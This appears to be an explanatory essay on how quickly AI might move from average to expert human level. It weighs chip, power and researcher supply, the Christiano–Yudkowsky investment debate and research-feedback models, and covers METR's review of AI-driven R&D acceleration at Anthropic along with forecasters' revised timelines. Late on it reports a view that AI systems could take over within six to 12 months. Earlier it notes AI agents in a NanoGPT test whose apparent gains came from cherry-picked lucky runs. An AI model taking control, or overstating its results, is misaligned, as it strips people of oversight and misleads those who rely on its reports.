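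Moody's thinks most of these companies can take on more debt, but it warns that higher financing costs could eventually slow their spending. By mid-2026 the companies had also made $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly don't appear in their reported debt, including about $1 trillion of data centre leases that had not yet begun. Shareholders are uneasy too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion of market value in one day after reporting its third-quarter results, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

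A single developer can still grow much faster than the industry. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, mostly to develop its Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. But while chips are scarce, some of the chips one company buys would otherwise have gone to others. Its surge can therefore change which laboratory reaches expert level first without greatly changing when that happens.

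Buyers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028, according to Moody's. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, so several US projects are trying to build their own power supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that the company still had more demand than it could supply.

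When supply can't expand, more money mainly raises prices. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81% in 2027, partly because of rising memory prices. If server prices rose by 20%, for example, 81% more spending would buy only about 51% more servers of the same kind. Newer chips offset some of this by doing more work per dollar, but the trend in training computation already includes that improvement.

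Developers could get around these limits for a while by moving computing from customers to research. If research used a quarter of their computing, diverting the rest would quadruple research computing almost at once. With λ at 0.5 and enough researchers to use the extra machines, that would halve the crossing time. But it would leave no computing for paying customers, so a company would need a very strong reason to do it for long.

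*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) treats AI progress as resulting from computing and from people in occupations relevant to AI research. The Cobb-Douglas formula, a common way to combine the two, raises each to a power and multiplies the results. If both powers are one half, ten times the computing and twice as many researchers give √(10 × 2), or about 4.5, times the effort. At λ = 0.5, a crossing that would have taken five years then takes 2.4, compared with 1.6 if the number of researchers had also grown tenfold.

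AI laboratories could plausibly double their staff by hiring from physics, mathematics and the rest of the software industry, but a tenfold increase would be much harder. Research effort across the economy grew 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes over fifty years. AI can grow faster by drawing people from other fields, but experienced AI researchers take years to train, and they have to teach the newcomers as well as do their own work. In 2021, Christiano expected investment to grow until the supply of skilled people limited it.

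### Would investors have waited?

The surge argument depends on investors holding back a lot of money until AI reaches ordinary human level. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that they won't. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will probably be able to build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. If it makes sense to raise a given sum for a system that could take over the world, it almost certainly made sense to raise half as much six months earlier for a system that could merely transform it, and to collect six months of enormous profits. Competing investors apply the same reasoning at every earlier stage, so by the time AI reaches the human range, they have already paid for most of the improvements worth buying, which leaves little room for a sudden increase in spending.

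Yudkowsky replied that slightly worse versions often earn very little. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, while the first AlphaFold wasn't. He also knew of no company with nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value. Regulation can further raise how capable a system must be before it earns much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if getting permission to sell it takes years. If early systems earn little, investors have less reason to fund the next ones, and investment can jump sharply after the first system that clearly works.

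Christiano accepted that individual projects can jump ahead, but he thought this was rare at the leading edge of a heavily funded field, because others have already found the easy gains. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Nothing like that has happened. The four companies' lifetime capital spending, which also includes things like warehouses, was about $1.5 trillion at the start of 2026 and will grow by roughly half this year.

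Events have mostly supported Christiano's view on the timing of investment. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion by July 2026, from systems that still fail at much of what professionals do. Capital spending by the four large companies is about seven times that revenue. As Christiano predicted, investors are paying for what they expect AI to become rather than waiting for it to match the best people.

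A better reason to expect a late surge is that the returns to automation rise sharply when almost all tasks are automated. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks at almost no cost, and people concentrate on the rest. Each worker's output is then multiplied by 1/(1 − f).

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

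In this example, going from automating 20% of tasks to 50% raises output by 60%, while going from 90% to 99% raises it tenfold. Spending $7 trillion a year would look reasonable to anyone who expected even a small share of the second gain, but investors might not believe in that gain until AI was close to achieving it. The example overstates the gains, because AI isn't free to run and many workers couldn't move to the remaining tasks, but returns would still rise steeply if both problems were moderate.

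Higher returns make investors willing to pay more, but they don't immediately increase the supply of memory chips, grid connections or trained researchers. A late surge could be very large if the main limit is how much investors will pay. However, order books for 2027 and 2028 suggest that the limit is supply, in which case much of the extra money would go into higher prices until new factories and power plants opened. Building them takes years, about as long as AI might take to move from average to expert human level.

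Christiano's view is also in tension with the belief that very capable AI is near. One forecaster pointed out that if fewer than seven tenfold increases in computing were enough to build something extremely powerful with the ideas of the time, investors were making a huge mistake by not paying for it. The rapid growth in spending since then suggests that they were investing too little in 2021. They may have misjudged AI again, but they can't be underinvesting by as large a factor, because there isn't enough money left to multiply spending as many times.

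A small group could also find a far better method and keep it secret. Other investors' spending would then be a poor guide to how fast progress could be. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested looking for algorithms that had suddenly made it possible to solve typical problems with a hundred times less computation. Christiano said that his view would probably change a lot if such jumps were common, and that he knew of none with significant economic impact. The commenter could offer only one example, which was unpublished and came from a niche area.

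### Why Go was different

Computer Go is the clearest case where something like the surge argument held. Go programs improved over thirty years, and DeepMind, with far more people and hardware than earlier teams, made the last of those gains in less than two years.

That was possible because spending on Go programming had been so low. A field that spends a million dollars a year can grow a hundredfold for $100 million, which a large company can fund without borrowing. But a hundredfold increase in the four companies' capital spending would bring it to about $73 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year.

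In the logarithmic version of the research model, adding researchers also helps a small team more than a large one. Going from two researchers to 20 raises the logarithm from 0.7 to 3.0, so research goes more than four times as fast, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 speeds it up by a third. The formula is wrong for very small teams, since it implies that one person working alone makes no progress, but early recruits probably do add more than later ones. Christiano made a similar point about AlphaGo in 2021. He thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers, and that even then they bring progress forward by only a few years.

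Parts of AI may still be as neglected as Go was. A laboratory with a thousand researchers may have had only two working on a particular kind of legal or engineering task, and it can move fifty more onto that task within weeks if customers start to pay for it. AI could then go from average to expert level at that task very quickly, even if total spending hardly changes. A surge across every skill would need new chips, new power plants and more people, and the industry is already adding these about as fast as it can.

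## Could AI systems supply the extra research effort?

AI systems already supply some of the extra research effort. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because Anthropic was using AI in its research. A laboratory that can run AI researchers on its own chips doesn't have to hire and train them, so AI could remove the shortage of skilled people that limits a surge in research, though not the shortage of chips. Experts disagree about whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups or level off.

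### Copies instead of hires

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. AI adds little to total research effort while its share is small, but at this pace it does most of the work within a few years. If AI does 1% of the research in some field, and its labour grows tenfold a year while human labour grows 5%, its share rises to about 9% after one year, 48% after two and 90% after three.

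| Year | AI labour | Human labour | Total | Growth in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 104 | 114 | 14% |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 209 | 84% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 115 | 1,115 | 433% |

Research effort would increase modestly in the first year, but two years later it would be growing fivefold a year without any extra hiring. A forecast based only on the first year would miss this acceleration.

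Copies also have advantages over new employees. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, points out that a human team often waits for the one person who understands some part of the project, whereas a laboratory can copy an AI that has the expertise. Copies don't get tired or leave for a competitor. The essay suggests that such advantages might make AI several times as productive as people of equal ability.

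The weakest assumption in the table's example is that AI and human labour are interchangeable. If an AI writes good code but can't tell promising ideas from unpromising ones, a thousand copies of it may add little once the laboratory has all the code it needs.

### When would the speed-up feed itself?

In the research model used for the surge, effort (R) came from outside and grew only if someone paid for it. With AI researchers, the technology itself supplies the effort. If a better algorithm does the same work with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies. So if AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, effort is proportional to the level of the technology, or R = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the research equation gives

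dA/dt = c × (kA)^λ × A^(1−β) = c × k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the exponent λ − β. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the technology improves, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, AI researchers still make progress, but the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the workforce grows, so each doubling takes longer.

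People often write the condition as λ/β > 1. This ratio is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort when both grow steadily, so it can be estimated from the doubling times used earlier to estimate β. For AI algorithms it is about 1.9 if research effort has grown as fast as capital spending, and about 0.7 if it has grown as fast as training computation. Forethought's published range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so it remains unclear whether the condition holds.

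The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, provides a small piece of evidence for a high ratio. Since January 2025, contestants have needed roughly the same amount of work for each 1% improvement, which implies that β is close to zero. But the figures for effort come from interviews with two contestants and guesses generated by a language model, and they leave out the work of other researchers whose ideas the contestants can borrow.

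The next table shows how much the ratio matters over the distance from average to top human level. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1 SD, covering that distance takes roughly a hundredfold improvement in algorithms. λ is 0.5 throughout. In the third column, the first doubling takes eight months, as it does today. In the last column, the AI workforce starts out supplying ten times today's research effort.

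| λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Hundredfold gain, starting at today's pace | Hundredfold gain, starting with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 15% shorter | 2.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 1 | The same | 4.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.7 | 17% longer | 7.3 years | 2.3 years |

Over this distance, the size of the AI workforce at the start matters at least as much as the feedback. A laboratory that started with ten times today's effort would cover it in 2.3 years even if the condition failed, which is less than the 2.9 years needed by a laboratory that started at today's pace and met the condition. The feedback matters more after that, because a ratio above 1 would keep making each doubling faster until the algorithms approached some physical limit.

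### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers mostly learn what works by training models, which requires chips. Second Thoughts gives this as a major reason to doubt an explosive rise in AI capability, and repeats a secondhand claim that companies with more graphics chips per person find it easier to recruit researchers. It argues that even a million copies of Einstein would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

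Chips and researchers can partly substitute for each other. If effort depends equally on both, in the Cobb-Douglas form used earlier, increasing AI labour a hundredfold with the same chips raises effort tenfold. With λ at 0.5, that makes research about 3.2 times as fast. When the supply of chips is fixed, effort grows only as the square root of A, so λ/β has to exceed 2 instead of 1 to meet the feedback condition. The higher of the two estimates for AI algorithms is 1.9, just below that threshold, and Forethought's central value is 1.2.

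The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and one in 20 leads to an improvement, so it makes five improvements. If AI chose experiments well enough that one in five succeeded, the laboratory would make 20, as many as it would with four times the chips and the original success rate. Second Thoughts suggests that a superhuman AI might have a thousandfold advantage if people routinely miss breakthroughs that the existing data would reveal, but perhaps only a threefold advantage if progress comes from a steady run of small successes.

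Better selection can't raise the success rate above 100%, so in this example it is worth at most a twentyfold increase in chips. To gain more, the AI would have to find experiments that each bring a larger improvement.

Better algorithms also let laboratories run experiments with fewer chips. If an experiment that needed 1,000 chips last year needs 300 this year, a fixed supply of chips supports more than three times as many experiments. That would bring the threshold for λ/β back towards 1. This works for ideas that a laboratory can test on small models, but the value of others becomes clear only in very large training runs, which have been getting more expensive. The need for these runs may be the hardest part of the bottleneck to avoid.

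### An expert programmer with average judgement

Choosing experiments is a large part of what AI researchers call research taste, judgement about which questions to pursue and when to give up on them. AI has improved quickly at programming, where a computer can check the answer. Research taste is harder to train because the result of a choice may take months to appear, and nobody sees what the rejected projects would have found.

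If AI speeds up only the programming, the rest of the work soon limits the overall speedup. Suppose programming takes 60% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 40% + 6% = 46% of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant programming would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. If the person in charge chooses projects no better than before, some of the extra speed goes into finishing weak projects sooner.

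In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers in two projects. The AI agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, but they fit the idea that AI's ability to carry out research has improved faster than its ability to judge it.

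The NanoGPT contest allows a comparison of people and AI agents in dollars. A person needs about 16 hours, at a cost of roughly $2,500, to speed up training by another 1%. Researchers gave AI agents the same problem, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds of training time. They looked for the agents' "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. An agent achieves more than a person only on budgets below that.

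After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' horizons were between zero and about $3,000. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurements, because the agents had only picked out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, equivalent to about 20 hours of a person's work, but further spending added little.

This test may understate the agents' abilities. They had constant access to more computing than they needed and wasted some of it, so experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The test also measured agents working alone, and a researcher working with an agent might do better than either alone. But a developer may have trained its model on this contest, which would inflate its results. NanoGPT is also far smaller than the models that leading laboratories train.

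### How much faster is Anthropic?

AI companies mostly use AI as an assistant, so the more direct way to measure its contribution is to see whether their models are improving faster. METR tried this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it data on training runs, computing and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR judged that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

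METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure METR considers very uncertain. METR found that AI contributes mostly by assisting the people who still run the research, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

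These findings seem to conflict with Epoch's index, on which the best public score has risen at a steady pace since September 2024. Part of the explanation is that METR also had scores for models available only inside Anthropic, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably describe the pace as unchanged apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos was released. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, before METR added the newer models.

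The acceleration might be smaller than 1.9-fold for several reasons. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at the other work people do. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration. And this is one company's record, so it can't show that the whole industry has sped up.

Outsiders also can't check the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended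 the redactions on the grounds that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. By his account, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, was more cautious than the private version, describing a significant speed-up from AI but less than a doubling. The private version's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid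 slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls in October, employees using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure they gave a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

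The two figures conflict less than they seem to. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, and AI speeds up mainly the algorithms. Training computation usually grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, so algorithms supply about 40% of the progress. If all staff really were 12 times as productive, computing for experiments grew only at its usual rate, and research effort depended equally on staff and computing, effort would be about 3.5 times as high. With λ at 0.5, algorithms would then improve 1.9 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.35 times as fast.

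Under these assumptions, even a twelvefold gain for every employee is too small to explain most of METR's central estimate. Either research depends less on computing than the calculation assumes, extra effort brings higher returns than λ = 0.5, or the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range. If either of the first two is true, the experimental bottleneck is weaker than many economists' models imply. METR saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of these limits several times during the study.

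In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work, and in OpenAI's data they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

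The rising share of research tasks that AI can do doesn't show how much faster research will get, because AI takes over the easiest work first and the remaining tasks may be the ones that delay everything else. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities useful for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

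### From median researcher to best researcher

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has built a forecast around the step from average to expert judgement in AI research. In its model, AI automates programming first, then research judgement, and then improves itself with little human help.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines two milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would choose it working alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

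To forecast the first milestone, the group extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up before extending the trend, because a speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help. If programmers went from 1.2 to 1.4 times their normal speed, AI's contribution would have doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4. The group prefers this method to its older one, which extended METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Nobody knew what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

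METR's findings at Anthropic changed the group's forecast abruptly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

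| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

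In the median case of the last method, AI's research judgement already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026 and would surpass that of a team of the best researchers about five months later. The human-tier study projected from test scores that moving from domain expert to top performer would take far longer, two and a half years.

The estimate of five months is fragile. It comes from the small fraction of runs that happened to match a result the model had given a very low probability, and a model that misses so badly may be wrong in its structure as well as its settings. Requiring the runs to also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gives a later date. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the overall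 result.

The simpler methods avoid some of this, but nearly all of them use about a year of data from one company. They assume that research judgement will keep improving at the recent rate until it matches that of the best researchers. Improvement could instead slow near that level, where there are fewer good examples to learn from and success takes longer to recognise. The trend lines also leave out further speed-ups from automation, which would bring the dates forward.

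The group's forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost everything. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, every forecaster in the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They changed their minds because of the speed-ups they had marked down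 in December.

### A year or decades?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a very fast climb. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. In a simple model by Tom Davidson, whom they cite, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. This condition is equivalent to λ/β > 1, so the forecast is only as reliable as the estimates of that ratio.

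Others who expect rapid progress are less sure of the date. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but says it would be surprising if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. It says some people have overreacted to METR's findings, because AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. It also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that investors wouldn't wait for human-level AI, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

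Forecasters who expected little acceleration in 2026 have had to revise their views. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Before METR's report, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress was accelerating, because Claude Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training computation. METR's data from inside Anthropic count against that explanation, but the public can't see the details Todd would need to check it.

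Second Thoughts expected AI to take years, if not decades, to go from modestly exceeding people to far exceeding them. Some of the essay's evidence is out of date, such as its claim that AI could write only small programs. Its argument that experiments and hardware limit research still applies. A doubling of pace doesn't refute it, because AI could make research two or three times as fast by taking over the programming, then add no more speed once every project is waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining, which is compatible with METR's later finding that research had become much faster.

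The two sides therefore make different predictions for 2027. If the feedback is strong and research judgement keeps improving, AI's contribution should keep growing every six months. If experiments are the main limit, the pace should settle at perhaps two or three times its old level, even as the number of AI researchers keeps rising. Scores from public models may show the difference late, since the strongest evidence of the 2026 acceleration came from models that Anthropic hadn't released.

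Even a Superhuman AI Researcher wouldn't bring AI to the top human level in every skill at the same time. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, abundant AI labour would help most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where reasoning and simulation can replace physical work. It would help less in drug development or particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. An AI learning to be an outstanding drug developer would also have to wait for those experiments, however many copies of it were running.
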